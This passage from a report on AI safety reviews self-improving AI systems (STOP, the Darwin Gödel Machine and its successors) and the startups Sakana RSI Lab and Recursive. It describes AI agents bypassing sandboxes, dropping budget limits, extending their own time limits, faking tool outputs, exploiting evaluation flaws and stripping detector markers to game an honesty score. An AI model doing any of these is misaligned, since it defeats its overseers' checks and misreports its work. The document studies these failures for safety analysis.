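A quarter of the 2020 projects were active on safety, and more than half had no identifiable position. Schmidhuber's company NNAISENSE and Goertzel's OpenCog were both among the 30 that were active or moderate. Fitzgerald and colleagues conclude that academic projects in particular did little about safety, but the gap looks modest in their counts, with 5 of 13 purely academic projects active or moderate, compared with 19 of 42 purely corporate ones. Two companies new to the survey, Monad and Susaro, made the favourable-outcome assumption explicitly, acknowledging the risks but dismissing them as implausible if people build AGI correctly.

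The figures are weaker evidence about what happened inside the projects. "Unspecified" means only that the researchers found no statement, and a project may do safety work that it never publishes. Published work could also be missed. The 2017 survey coded a project called Leabra as unspecified because it overlooked a paper from that year, and the later survey changed the code to moderate. Six other projects were active in 2017 but became publicly visible only afterwards. The team searched only in English, so it probably missed others.

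Public statements can also mislead in the other direction. Only three of the 45 projects based at companies stated profit as a goal, which doesn't mean the other 42 had no interest in it. If documents leave out something so obvious, they may also make a project look more careful than it is. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest that some projects may behave recklessly while presenting themselves as responsible.

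The code "active" is also very broad. It covers any dedicated safety effort, from a research programme to a much smaller commitment, even if the project dismissed most safety concerns. It does not record whether anyone had listed the ways the project's own system could fail or decided who would watch for failures. The researchers recommend interviewing the people involved next, since those questions are hard to answer from a website.

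## Two programs that rewrote their own code

A survey of websites can show whether a project discusses safety, but not whether its safeguards work. Two later projects provide better evidence because their researchers ran the improvement loop and published what went wrong. The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) of 2023 and the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) of 2025 both rewrote their own scaffolds but left the weights of their language models fixed. Unlike the original Gödel machine, they judged changes by test results and didn't require proof that a change was worth making. The models they used are now several generations old, so failure rates for current models may be quite different from those below.

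### How STOP improves its own improver

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built their system around an "improver", a program that uses a language model to make another piece of code better. An improver I receives a utility function u, which scores any solution, along with a first solution s and the language model L. It returns a new solution,

s′ = I(u, s, L),

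and it has done its job if u(s′) is well above u(s). The researchers wrote the first improver, called the seed improver, by hand. It gives the model the current solution and a description of the utility function, asks for several better versions, scores them all and returns the winner.

Since an improver is also a piece of code, it can work on itself. For that it needs a utility function that scores improvers. STOP uses a meta-utility, which is the average score that an improver reaches on a set D of ordinary tasks:

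û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L)),

where the sum runs over the tasks (u, s) in D. Each generation is whatever the previous generation produces when it runs on its own code:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L).

In the first round, for example, the seed improver sends its own source code to the model and gets back several rewritten improvers. It tests each one on the ordinary tasks and averages the scores. The best one then runs the next round, where it may use a different search method.

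Zelikman and colleagues chose this measure on the intuition that a program that is good at improving ordinary solutions is more likely to be good at improving itself. But they acknowledge as a limitation that the meta-utility measures an improver's quality only indirectly, and they warn that an improver can get better at the task without getting better at optimising itself.

### Which models improved

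The main test was a puzzle called learning parity with noise. A program receives strings of ten bits, each with a label that depends on whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4, average performance on fresh puzzles across five runs rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. It fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only 3 of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 produced a gain of at least 3 per cent.

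GPT-3.5 failed in ways that the researchers did not see with GPT-4. It was more likely to suggest strategies, such as randomly replacing text in a small share of lines, that did little damage to a short solution to the puzzle but broke the improver's longer code. When most rewrites did harm, the loop could select an improver that simply returned its input, after which nothing changed. STOP keeps only one improver at a time, so after one bad generation, all later versions are built from it. This failure is probably not dangerous, since the system just gets worse at its job. But the same loop, with the same seed program, improved or decayed depending on the model inside it, so a plan that assumes the system will improve needs evidence for the particular model it will use.

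The gains with GPT-4 extended beyond the puzzle. Zelikman and colleagues tested one of the better improvers, after four rounds, on five tasks they had not used to develop it. It beat the seed improver on all five, by 1.5 percentage points on an assignment problem and by 54 points on a logic problem called 3-SAT. The rewrites relied on general search methods, such as keeping several of the best attempts and working on all of them.

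### Reward hacking and the sandbox in STOP

One program in the experiment scored more than 1,000 per cent for accuracy on the parity puzzle. The scoring code divided the number of matches between predictions and correct answers by the number of test strings, but didn't check how the predictions were arranged. If a program returns 30 predictions in a column and the 30 correct answers are in a row, standard numerical software compares every prediction with every answer, making 900 comparisons. If half of them match, the score is 450 divided by 30, or 1,500 per cent. This score is obviously impossible, but if the scoring code had capped results at 100 per cent, the same bug would have looked like a perfect solution.

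The improvers were also limited in how often they could call the language model and the utility function. When the researchers did not strictly enforce these limits, most of the generated programs obeyed them at first. But the programs that ignored them scored better, so the loop selected those. The researchers had written the limits into the seed improver, and later versions often left them out, with "simplification" as the stated reason. Zelikman and colleagues responded by moving the limits into the description of the utility function, which the improver does not rewrite, and by passing the model to the improver as a software object that enforces its own limits. In at least one case, a generated program tried to create a new object with higher limits.

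To measure how often this happened, the researchers added a sandbox with an on/off setting and had each model write 10,000 independent improvements of the seed improver. They then searched each program's text for signs that it would run code outside the sandbox. A second version of the seed improver included a warning not to change the setting.

| Programs that bypassed the sandbox | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
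|---|---|---|
| Seed improver had no warning | 0.42% (0.31–0.57%) | 0.12% (0.07–0.21%) |
| Seed improver included the warning | 0.46% (0.35–0.61%) | 0.17% (0.11–0.27%) |

The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals. The rates are slightly higher with the warning, but the difference is not statistically significant for either model, so the experiment provides no evidence that the warning helped or backfired. GPT-4 bypassed the sandbox more than twice as often as the weaker model. The search only looked for two telltale pieces of text, so it could have missed a subtler method.

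A rate of 0.42 per cent is about one program in 240. If the attempts are independent, a loop that generates 165 candidates has an even chance of producing at least one that bypasses the sandbox. What happens to that candidate depends on its score. The experiment counted proposals and did not follow them through selection, but the budget example shows how a rare shortcut can become the standard design once it raises the score.

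The comments in the generated programs contained nothing malicious and described removing the sandbox as a way to improve efficiency. Zelikman and colleagues point out that a model's "intent" is hard to define, but the comments still matter in practice because a reviewer who only skimmed them would see a routine optimisation.

The researchers anticipated such failures and ran the experiment partly to study them. They argue in their ethics statement that it is better to meet these problems with GPT-4 in a simplified setting than with more powerful models in real use, and that current models disabled the sandbox in crude ways that were easy to detect. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but it also means that the detection method was good enough only because the models were weak.

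### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps every working version it produces, including weak ones, whereas STOP kept only one improver. Sakana AI developed the system with a research group at the University of British Columbia. The system starts from one simple coding agent, a frozen language model with a command line and a file editor that can only overwrite whole files. The later agents descend from this one, forming a family tree that the researchers call the archive.

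1. Parent selection: the system picks an agent from the archive at random, with better odds for agents that score well and have few children.
2. Diagnosis: a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the agent's code and the log of a task it failed. It suggests one general improvement and phrases it as a request to a programmer.
3. Self-modification: the parent carries out the request on its own code, and the result is a child.
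4. Evaluation: the child attempts a set of programming tasks.
5. Retention: the child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The odds in the first step are proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks that the agent solves and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solves half the tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves only 30 per cent but has no children gets about 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be the next parent. No agent's chance falls to zero unless it solves everything, in which case the system stops using it as a parent.

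The researchers tested the system on two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and they used a version that people had checked for solvability. Polyglot consists of exercises in several programming languages. On SWE-bench, a new agent first attempts 10 tasks to check whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. An agent that solves over 40 per cent of these 60 and ranks among the best two in the archive attempts another 140. On Polyglot, an agent first attempts 10 tasks, then 50 more if it solves over 40 per cent of them.

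Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, and the stages were meant to avoid spending that much on agents that didn't work. That purpose differs from the purpose of staged testing, though the two look similar. An agent that passed a stage gained no new access or autonomy, and every stage tested only coding.

### Results and baselines

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0 per cent for the first agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions of the system. In one, the first agent made all the modifications, so gains in coding ability could not improve later modifications. The other had no archive, and each new agent descended from the latest one that still worked. The table gives Polyglot scores on the smaller set of tasks used during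 the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (subset) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes all modifications | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Most of the system's improvement depended on the archive. Without it, self-modification gained 3 points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. With the archive but no self-improvement, the gain on SWE-bench was 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. That leaves 11 points for the recursive part, which gives the system its name and most of its interest. The difference is substantial if it holds up, but the researchers report no repeated runs on SWE-bench, where a full run cost about $22,000 and each reduced version about $10,000. They report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3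 points, so that result at least doesn't look like luck.

Most of the changes were the kind a competent programmer would make. One agent replaced the crude file editor with one that could view selected lines and replace a single passage. Another added a check that rejected any solution that edited only the tests, and allowed up to three attempts in total. The best SWE-bench agent also worked with models that were not used in its development. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5 per cent, against 19.0 per cent for the first agent. Zhang and colleagues draw the same conclusion for Polyglot, but the evidence there is much weaker. With two other models, the best Polyglot agent beat the first agent by only 1.3 and 1.2 points.

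### The assumption behind the score

The design depends on what Zhang and colleagues call a key assumption, namely that a higher benchmark score indicates better coding ability and therefore a better ability to self-modify. Both steps can fail. A score can rise without better coding if the model saw the tasks in training, which the researchers consider likely for SWE-bench. The step from coding to self-modification is plausible because the agent modifies itself by editing code, but o1 decided what to change, so an agent's score reflects at most its skill at carrying out a modification another model chose.

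The DGM's results are mixed on this. Among the agents that the full system produced on SWE-bench, 51.3 per cent could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the first agent made all the modifications. This suggests that better coders make better modifiers. However, the figure was also 32.5 per cent for the version without an archive, even though its agents modified themselves.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption more directly in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. They let the DGM build a family tree of agents, then compared each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. If the assumption held well, the two would be closely correlated. The correlation was 0.285 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.383 on Polyglot, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. An agent's score therefore only weakly predicts how well its best descendant will do.

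The archive partly protects the DGM against this weakness. Because low-scoring agents can still become parents, the search can recover when the score is a poor guide. This happened in the published run, where the best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents. The design has no similar protection for safety. An agent that solved more tasks by taking dangerous shortcuts would have had better odds of becoming a parent, because the formula did not penalize the shortcuts.

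*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the DGM with the same first author, calls this reliance on matching skills a "limiting assumption". It gives the example of an agent that writes poetry, which would not get better at editing its own code by writing better poems.

### What the safety section covered

The abstract of *Darwin Gödel Machine*, a paper at the 2026 conference ICLR, mentions sandboxing and human oversight as precautions in all the experiments. The paper's safety section and ethics statement give more detail:

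- Sandboxing: agents ran and modified themselves in isolated environments with strict time limits, limited network access and no ability to change the host computer.
- Logging: the archive kept every code change and test result together with the agent's ancestry, so a person could trace any agent back to the first one or restore an earlier version.
- Fixed parts: agents could change their own tools, prompts and workflow. They could not change the weights of the models, the rules for choosing parents or the rules for keeping the archive.

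The safety section limits self-modification to the agent's own Python code, but the ethics statement describes the scope as that code "and evaluation harnesses". The statement should have explained whether agents could edit the harnesses.

The "human oversight" involved researchers monitoring scores and code changes, but according to an appendix, the system evaluated proposed modifications without human intervention. People could audit the loop, but nobody had to approve a change before the next generation built on it. The safety section does not state how often anyone read the changes or what finding would have stopped a run. It suggests exploring a part of the system that agents cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

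Zhang and colleagues predicted the main dangers quite accurately. They warned that changes made only to improve benchmark performance could introduce vulnerabilities or unwanted behaviour, that a benchmark that leaves out safety could let misalignment grow over generations, and that agents might become too complicated for people to understand. In an FMEA worksheet, these warnings would provide good entries for failure modes and effects but little under detection. The sandbox limits what a bad agent can reach, but only a person who reads the code changes would find out that the agent had gone bad.

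The researchers also let information from the evaluator reach the modification process. The agents never saw the private SWE-bench tests while they worked on a task, but o1 saw them when it wrote its suggestions, so a suggestion could have carried hints about the answers into an agent's code. Zhang and colleagues raise this possibility. They prompted o1 to keep its suggestions general, and they found no sign of memorised answers when they inspected the logs and modifications by hand. That is useful evidence, but withholding the tests from o1 would have been more reliable.

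### The agent that removed the markers

The clearest failure occurred in a side experiment meant to make the agents more honest. When a conversation grew long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote text that looked like a command and its output without running anything. In one example, it wrote a complete report of six passing tests, none of which had run. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that the false report stays in the agent's context, so the agent later proceeds as if its code had passed.

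The researchers asked the DGM to fix this and designed a new score for it. Whenever an agent used a tool, its code added special markers to the record. If the same markers appeared in text that the model had written, the model had imitated a tool call, and the detector counted it as a false report. On each of three SWE-bench tasks, an agent could earn up to one point for avoiding false reports and, if it had none, up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the tasks, with a maximum of 2.0.

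In a run of 150 iterations, agent 96 scored 1.67 with a solution the researchers judged to be genuine. Its ancestors had improved the records of tool use, then tried several remedies, such as deleting from the text any reported tool call that had not taken place. Agent 114, from the same run, scored 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers that the detector searched for from its own code and recorded tool use in a different format. The detector therefore found no false reports, although the model was as likely as before to make them.

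Both agents changed the text that the detector examined, and they differ less than their labels suggest. Agent 96 deleted invented test results, which kept them from misleading it later, so it addressed at least part of the underlying problem. Agent 114 left the invented results in place and hid them from the detector. The score could not distinguish deleting the results from hiding them, and it incorrectly ranked agent 114 higher.

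The researchers expected some form of cheating, so they hid the detection functions from the agents, which had gamed the score more often when they could read them. They also told the agents not to change the markers. But the markers were part of the code that the agents could edit, so only an instruction protected that half of the evaluator. In STOP, an instruction had not visibly reduced the rate of sandbox bypasses either. The evaluator's weakness is close to the loss scenario from the STPA example at the start of this report, in which a release gate depends on a log that the agent itself writes.

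They found the problem by reading the code changes. Sakana AI credits the archive's record of every modification for the detection, and says that although this case was easy to detect, preventing such attempts needs more work. It was easy because a perfect score after two steps was suspicious, the ancestry was short enough for a person to read in full, and the change was in ordinary code.

A slightly different set-up would have hidden the change that disabled the detector. If the loop had reported only its scores, agent 114 would have appeared as the best result of the run. If it had scored 1.8 after forty modifications, most of them useful, a reviewer would have had much less reason to search for this one. The comment beside the change described it as a switch to a structured format, which sounds as routine as the "efficiency" cited in STOP's programs as a reason for turning off the sandbox.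 If the system had modified its weights instead of its scaffold, a reviewer might have had no readable change to find.

The paper reports the failure openly, but in an appendix. The main safety section cites the same experiment only as an example of how self-improvement might make AI safer, and it states that the researchers found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. "Malicious" may well be the wrong word for agent 114, but someone who read only the safety section would miss the paper's most important safety result, which is that an agent disobeyed instructions by disabling a safety check.

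### What the successors changed

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) is a response to the weak link between an agent's score and its prospects as a parent. Schmidhuber is among its developers. Instead of judging an agent by its own score, it pools the results of the agent and all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade:

CMP(a) = successes in the clade of a / (successes + failures in the clade of a).

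CMP stands for clade-metaproductivity. Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and has two children that solve 24 each. Together the three solve 78 of 180, so A's CMP is 43 per cent. Agent B solves only 24, but its two children solve 33 and 36, which gives it a CMP of 93/180, or 52 per cent. The HGM would be more likely to build on B, although A is the better coder. The system also tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop spending money on an agent that keeps failing.

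Wang and colleagues report that their estimate correlates with later success at 0.778 on SWE-bench and 0.626 on Polyglot, about two to three times the DGM's figures. With newer models and a limit of 800 task evaluations, the HGM's best agent solved 56.7 per cent of 60 SWE-bench tasks and the DGM's best solved 53.3 per cent, a difference of two tasks. The reduction in computation is more convincing, as the HGM used 517 processor-hours and the DGM used 1,231. On Polyglot, the HGM scored 30.5 per cent to the DGM's 27.1 per cent and used about a seventh of the time.

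They also prove that a system with perfect knowledge of CMP could imitate a Gödel machine, under certain assumptions. One is that only the final agent's score on the tasks counts. This simplifies the mathematics but gives no weight to anything that happens during development. By this standard, a run in which an intermediate agent escaped from its sandbox would be as good as one in which nothing went wrong, if their final agents scored the same.

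The HGM, whose code builds on the DGM's, changed the evaluation method much more than the safety measures. Its ethics statement acknowledges that an agent that can rewrite itself may change in unexpected ways, and in response cites a sandbox and the value of observing such systems early. Pooling scores across a family of agents, or clade, could make cheating a worse problem. If an agent finds a way to cheat and its children inherit it, their inflated results raise the standing of the whole clade.

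Other successors have made more of the loop editable. In *Hyperagents*, agents can rewrite the procedure that decides what to improve, which was fixed in the DGM. They cannot change the evaluation or, in the main experiments, how parents are chosen. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task, so there is little opportunity to test a change separately before it is used.

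Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, went further and let the evaluators evolve as well. They argue that a fixed evaluator leaves systems like the DGM and HGM open to reward hacking and becomes useless once agents reach its maximum score. Because letting a system improve its own evaluators could make cheating easier, they added restrictions. The evaluator stays frozen during each phase of the search. At the end of a phase, a new evaluator can replace it only by scoring higher on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as code changes that people accepted or rejected. This set plays much the same role as Gong and colleagues' reference evaluator J*. When an evaluator is replaced, the system also deletes the scores that depended on the old one.

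If the measured accuracy of every judge is within η of its true accuracy Q on these examples, then

Q(new judge) ≥ Q(old judge) − 2η.

If the measurement error is at most 2 points, for instance, a replacement can be at most 4 points worse than the judge it replaces. The researchers also divide their data into three parts. Agents can learn from the first, the system selects agents and judges on the second, and nobody uses the third until the search is over. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, with the much newer model GPT-6 Astra, the best agent solved 82.1 per cent of the tasks in the third part, compared with 75.0 per cent for a version with fixed evaluators.

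These are better protections against a corrupted score than the DGM had, but they cover only what the fixed examples measure. A judge that agrees with people about which code changes to accept may still miss an agent that disables its own monitoring, unless the examples include a similar case.

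## New companies founded to build self-improving AI

In 2026, people behind the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) began to pursue the same idea on a much larger scale. Recursive Superintelligence, now usually called Recursive, announced itself in May. One of its co-founders is Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia. Four of the company's employees wrote the DGM paper with him, according to *Recursive Superintelligence*, an account of the company by its investor GV. In June, Sakana AI, which had developed the DGM with Clune's university, set up a research group in Tokyo called the RSI Lab.

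Readers can judge how much failure analysis a plan contains by asking which failures it lists, what would cause them, how anyone would detect them, what would stop the work, and what evidence supports the answers. Both organisations' public plans are short and partly meant to recruit staff. Where a plan has a gap, the company may still have done the analysis internally, but outsiders have nothing to check.

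### Sakana AI's RSI Lab

Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* sets out four phases. The company first builds models designed for agents instead of chat. These models then power an "AI Scientist", a system that carries out research from the first idea to the finished paper. In the third phase, agents write, benchmark and verify the code of the models they run on, and begin to upgrade themselves. In the last phase, countries and institutions without huge data centres use the same methods to build their own AI.

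Sakana expects to do this with few trials and modest computing power. It cites ShinkaEvolve, a program-search system that solved optimisation problems with only 150 samples. The Decoder's *Sakana AI bets AI that improves itself* calls the direction plausible but notes that nobody has yet proved that self-improving systems can offset the advantage of large data centres.

The plan also names three failures that Sakana has seen in its own systems:

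- Drift: an evolutionary loop moves "off-distribution", into conditions unlike those it started from.
- Benchmark gains that fail in use: a self-modification passes its tests but does not work in deployment.
- Shortcuts: agents find ways around the constraints they were given.

Sakana calls these the central engineering problem of RSI. Two of the company's earlier systems show what they mean in practice.

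The AI Scientist, which Sakana released in August 2024, wrote and ran its own machine-learning experiments under a time limit. Sakana reported at the time that when some experiments ran too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, it added a command that made its script restart itself repeatedly. A limit in code that the system can edit is no stronger than an instruction, as with STOP's budget limits and the DGM's markers. Sakana recommended strict sandboxing for anyone running the AI Scientist.

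Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer, released in February 2025, produced programs that passed their tests but failed in use. It wrote kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's basic operations on a graphics chip. Sakana claimed that these kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as common operations in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Outside engineers soon reran some of them and found that one kernel with a claimed speed-up of about 150 times was about three times slower than the ordinary version. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the check for correct answers in some cases. The company strengthened the evaluation and said it would revise its paper.

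People outside the company found this error after publication. As with STOP's impossible accuracy score, a smaller error might have gone unnoticed. A closed improvement loop would next have installed the kernel in the software that trains the next model, where no outsider could have rerun it.

Sakana's plan gives no example of drift. Drift may be the hardest of the three failure modes to detect, because the loop has moved away from the conditions its tests were built for. To help detect failures in general, Sakana promises to publish negative results and to design its loops with "verifiable safeguards" from the start, but it does not describe a safeguard or a result that would make it pause.

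The four phases also differ from staged testing because the plan sets no test that a system must pass before agents start to rewrite their own foundations. In the third phase, the agents verify their own code. After what happened with the AI CUDA Engineer, the obvious precaution would be to have the code verified by something the agents cannot influence.

As evidence, Sakana AI lists its systems' achievements, including the DGM's 30-point gain and first place for its ALE-Agent in a programming contest with 804 human participants. These achievements are relevant to whether self-improvement will work, but none of them measures how often a system breaks a constraint.

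Low computing needs could also create a risk that the plan does not discuss. If self-improvement works on a modest national budget, it also works for a careless group with a similar budget, and regulators could not find that group by looking for very large data centres. Sakana sees spreading the technology as the purpose of the work, and wider access might well prevent a few companies from controlling it. But the more groups run their own improvement loops, the harder it is to stop a method that turns out to be dangerous.

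### Recursive Superintelligence

Recursive came out of stealth on 13 May with $650 million in funding and a valuation of $4.65 billion (The Next Web, 2026). Its chief executive is Richard Socher, a former chief scientist at the software company Salesforce. On its home page at the time, Recursive argued that AI could improve itself through the same open-ended process as biological and cultural evolution, which build up an archive of different discoveries, each of which can lead to others. It would start with the science of AI and then move to other sciences.

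Two sentences on that page dealt directly with safety. In them, the company promised to prioritise safety throughout and said it must maximise benefits while reducing risks. These are intentions, and neither sentence identifies anything that could go wrong. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) reports that by November the company's website described its goal as "safe, self-improving superintelligence".

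GV says the system learns to identify its own limitations, write its own benchmarks and rewrite its own code. This matters more for safety than either earlier statement, because a system that writes its own benchmarks controls part of its own evaluation. That need not be disastrous if people also keep a fixed test that the system cannot change, as in the Red Queen Gödel Machine, but GV does not mention one.

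Recursive's technical work contains much more failure analysis than its mission statement does. *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (Socher, 2026) describes an automated research system that checks each result for reward hacking and random variation before treating it as progress. Recursive tried the system on three public benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
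| NanoChat Autoresearch | Train the best small language model on a small computing budget (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| NanoGPT Speedrun | Train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible | 79.7 s | 77.5 s |
| SOL-ExecBench | Write 235 fast kernels (1.0 is the estimated optimum) | 0.699 | 0.754 |

BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*, a summary of the company's own article, reports reward hacking attempts on all three. The kernel tasks were the worst affected. Some programs stored earlier outputs, kept data from one run to the next, or exploited how the test measured time. Recursive responded with increasingly strict automatic checks, and it keeps developing the evaluator as the system gets better at searching. For NanoChat, it also removed reward hacks from the earlier record before comparing its own result with that record. It tested its result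 with ten random seeds (starting values for the random choices in training), which makes a lucky run a less likely explanation.

This is an improvement on the AI CUDA Engineer, where outsiders had to find the same kind of cheating, but the checks cannot show how many hacks they missed. Stronger models still have this problem. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes an experiment in which several AI models tried to speed up the training of an image classifier. All of them tried to change what the test harness measured. Anthropic's Fable did this most persistently and ingeniously, and it was also the only model to find a record-breaking new solution. The harness measured a 22.0 per cent improvement on the previous record, but that figure included the effect of Fable's reward hacks.

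The choice of benchmarks also limits what the results can show. According to Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, the company picked tasks with clear metrics, relatively low variance, and evaluators that it could harden against reward hacks. These conditions are sensible for a first experiment, but Chen and colleagues' ranking of evaluators suggests that success on such tasks is weak evidence about research that is harder to check.

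Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, says in Schlak's (2026) article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* that verification is the real gap on the way to autonomous systems. He suggests that a loop may halt after its first round if the AI cannot tell whether its work is any good. A halt would be one of the safer outcomes, because a system that misjudges its own work might instead keep accumulating bad changes while its score rises.

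### What Flint shows about the loop

On 21 October 2026, Recursive released its first model, Flint, a coding model small enough to run on a laptop. Recursive's *Introducing Flint* says that the company's automated research system, the Eureka Machine, helped develop nearly every part of the model, and that a small team of people and agents finished the work in under four months.

To build Flint, the Eureka Machine began with a design that had 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion were active for each piece of text. It tried other arrangements and arrived at 40 billion, with 2.5 billion active. After training, it searched for ways to compress the model and settled on storing the output layer in 4 bits per number, against common practice. It then trained the compressed model to imitate the 16-bit original, which brought the scores to within 0.7 points of the original's. It also wrote kernels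 for Apple and Nvidia chips. Nvidia reported that this code made Flint 55 per cent faster on one of its machines, according to Constantin's *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI* (2026). Nvidia is an investor in Recursive. Recursive measured Flint's coding scores itself, as Infobae's *Una startup liberó un modelo de IA que habría sido construido* (2026) points out.

This is not yet full RSI by Socher's standard, which requires a system to recognise its own shortcomings and be able to update all of its own machinery, including its training, in the next version. Socher calls improving a separate model "autoresearch". Flint is an example of autoresearch unless the company uses it to improve the Eureka Machine, so its release cannot show whether a closed loop would stay safe over several generations.

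Recursive's Flint model shows how an unusual design decision, in this case a 4-bit output layer, can pass an evaluation. The announcement names six benchmarks, which cover coding and following instructions. If the 4-bit layer had made Flint more willing to help with a harmful request, those scores would not reveal it. Recursive has also published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. Outsiders can therefore look for faults, but the company can no longer recall every copy if they find a serious one.

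In July, Recursive signed a $410 million agreement to run its research system on Amazon's cloud computers. Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026) quotes Socher saying that the company's advantage "will compound" as its research loops run autonomously. This assumes a favourable outcome, but undetected errors can also compound in those loops.

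| Question | Sakana AI's RSI Lab | Recursive |
|---|---|---|
| Which failures does it name? | Drift, benchmark gains that fail in use, shortcuts | Reward hacking and chance results, in its technical work |
| What would cause them? | Not explained in the plan, though earlier projects provide examples | Stored outputs, data kept between runs, timing tricks |
| How would it detect them? | "Verifiable safeguards", not described | Correctness checks and repeated runs |
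| What would stop the work? | Not stated | Checks can reject a result, but the mission statement gives no condition for stopping the project |
| What evidence does it offer? | Capability results | Capability results, plus cases of cheating that it caught |

Recursive's answers are more concrete, but they address only whether an improvement is real. A system can get better at research and still take access that nobody gave it. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes another failure that neither plan mentions. A laboratory's research agents have insider access to its most sensitive code, data and models, so someone who compromised an agent could subtly influence the systems it helps to build. Benchmark checks would probably miss this, because the attacker could leave performance unchanged.

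### Clune's reasons for building it

Clune has given a fuller defence than either company. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he says he has thought about the dangers for over a decade and lost sleep over them. He gives three reasons for going ahead: the benefits are likely to outweigh the risks, someone will build self-improving AI in any case, and the same methods can help make AI safer.

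Clune's argument from benefits starts with present suffering, such as children dying of leukaemia and people lacking clean water or schooling. He thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and create abundance without further damage to the planet. Delaying these benefits would prolong suffering, which critics of AI development do not always take into account. But Clune moves from what superintelligence could do to what it will do, a step Yudkowsky criticised with his example of giant cheesecakes. A superintelligence able to cure leukaemia will do so only if it has suitable goals and the people who control it allow it to.

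The comparison also leaves out a third option, which is to build the technology later. Suppose that another year of safety work would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10 to 9 per cent, and that a catastrophe would destroy everything people could otherwise gain. Waiting is worthwhile unless the delay loses more than about 1 per cent of the total benefits. These numbers are invented, and Clune may believe that a year of waiting would reduce the risk by much less. The argument depends on an estimate of that reduction, but his essay doesn't give one.

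Clune and colleagues at Recursive have worked on Rainbow Teaming, which automatically generates many different prompts that might make a model misbehave. NDTV's *When AI Builds AI* describes it as two AI systems that evolve together, one constantly probing the other for weaknesses. Another method, Automated Capability Discovery, has a model look for surprising abilities and failures. Clune argues that such tools help people understand weaknesses and patch them automatically.

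This is the best supported of his reasons, because the tools exist and can try far more attacks than human testers could. They would be useful in any improvement loop. But they mainly test how a model responds to prompts, and several failures in this report occurred in the scoring code, the time limits, and the markers that a detector relied on. Automatic patching could also reward a model for hiding a fault instead of fixing it, as the DGM's detector did with agent 114.

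Clune wrote about the underlying difficulty with Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman in a 2020 article, "Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI: Tensions Between Control and Creativity". An open-ended algorithm is valuable because it finds things its designers did not think of, which also means they cannot list in advance everything it might do. Tighter limits make the search more predictable but may rule out the discoveries that justified it. The three researchers treat it as an unsolved question whether people can control this kind of creativity both productively and predictably.

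This is in tension with Recursive's home page, which presents it as an attraction of the method that evolution keeps "innovating forever". Automated testers don't remove the tension. One that searches only where its designers tell it to may miss a new kind of failure, and although an open-ended tester can search more widely, nobody can say when it has searched enough.

Conitzer, who works on game theory, has a more general objection to having AI do the safety work. He welcomes help from capable systems, but argues that if people automate alignment research completely, the last system they build for that purpose is also their last piece of alignment work, and everything afterwards depends on whether they got that system right. This doesn't refute Clune, who does not propose to remove people entirely, but it becomes more relevant as the loop gets faster and its human supervisors understand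 less of what it is doing.

### Starting because a rival might

Clune's remaining reason is that humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so people who care about safety should be among those who build it. Conitzer analyses a similar choice as a game. Two players each decide whether to start RSI. A player who starts it gains 1, the other player gains nothing, and each RSI process causes expected damage r to both. If the damage from two processes adds up, the payoffs are as follows, with the first player's given first.

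| | Second player starts | Second player does not |
|---|---|---|
| First player starts | 1 − 2r, 1 − 2r | 1 − r, −r |
| First player does not | −r, 1 − r | 0, 0 |

Whatever the other player does, starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − r. The result depends on r:

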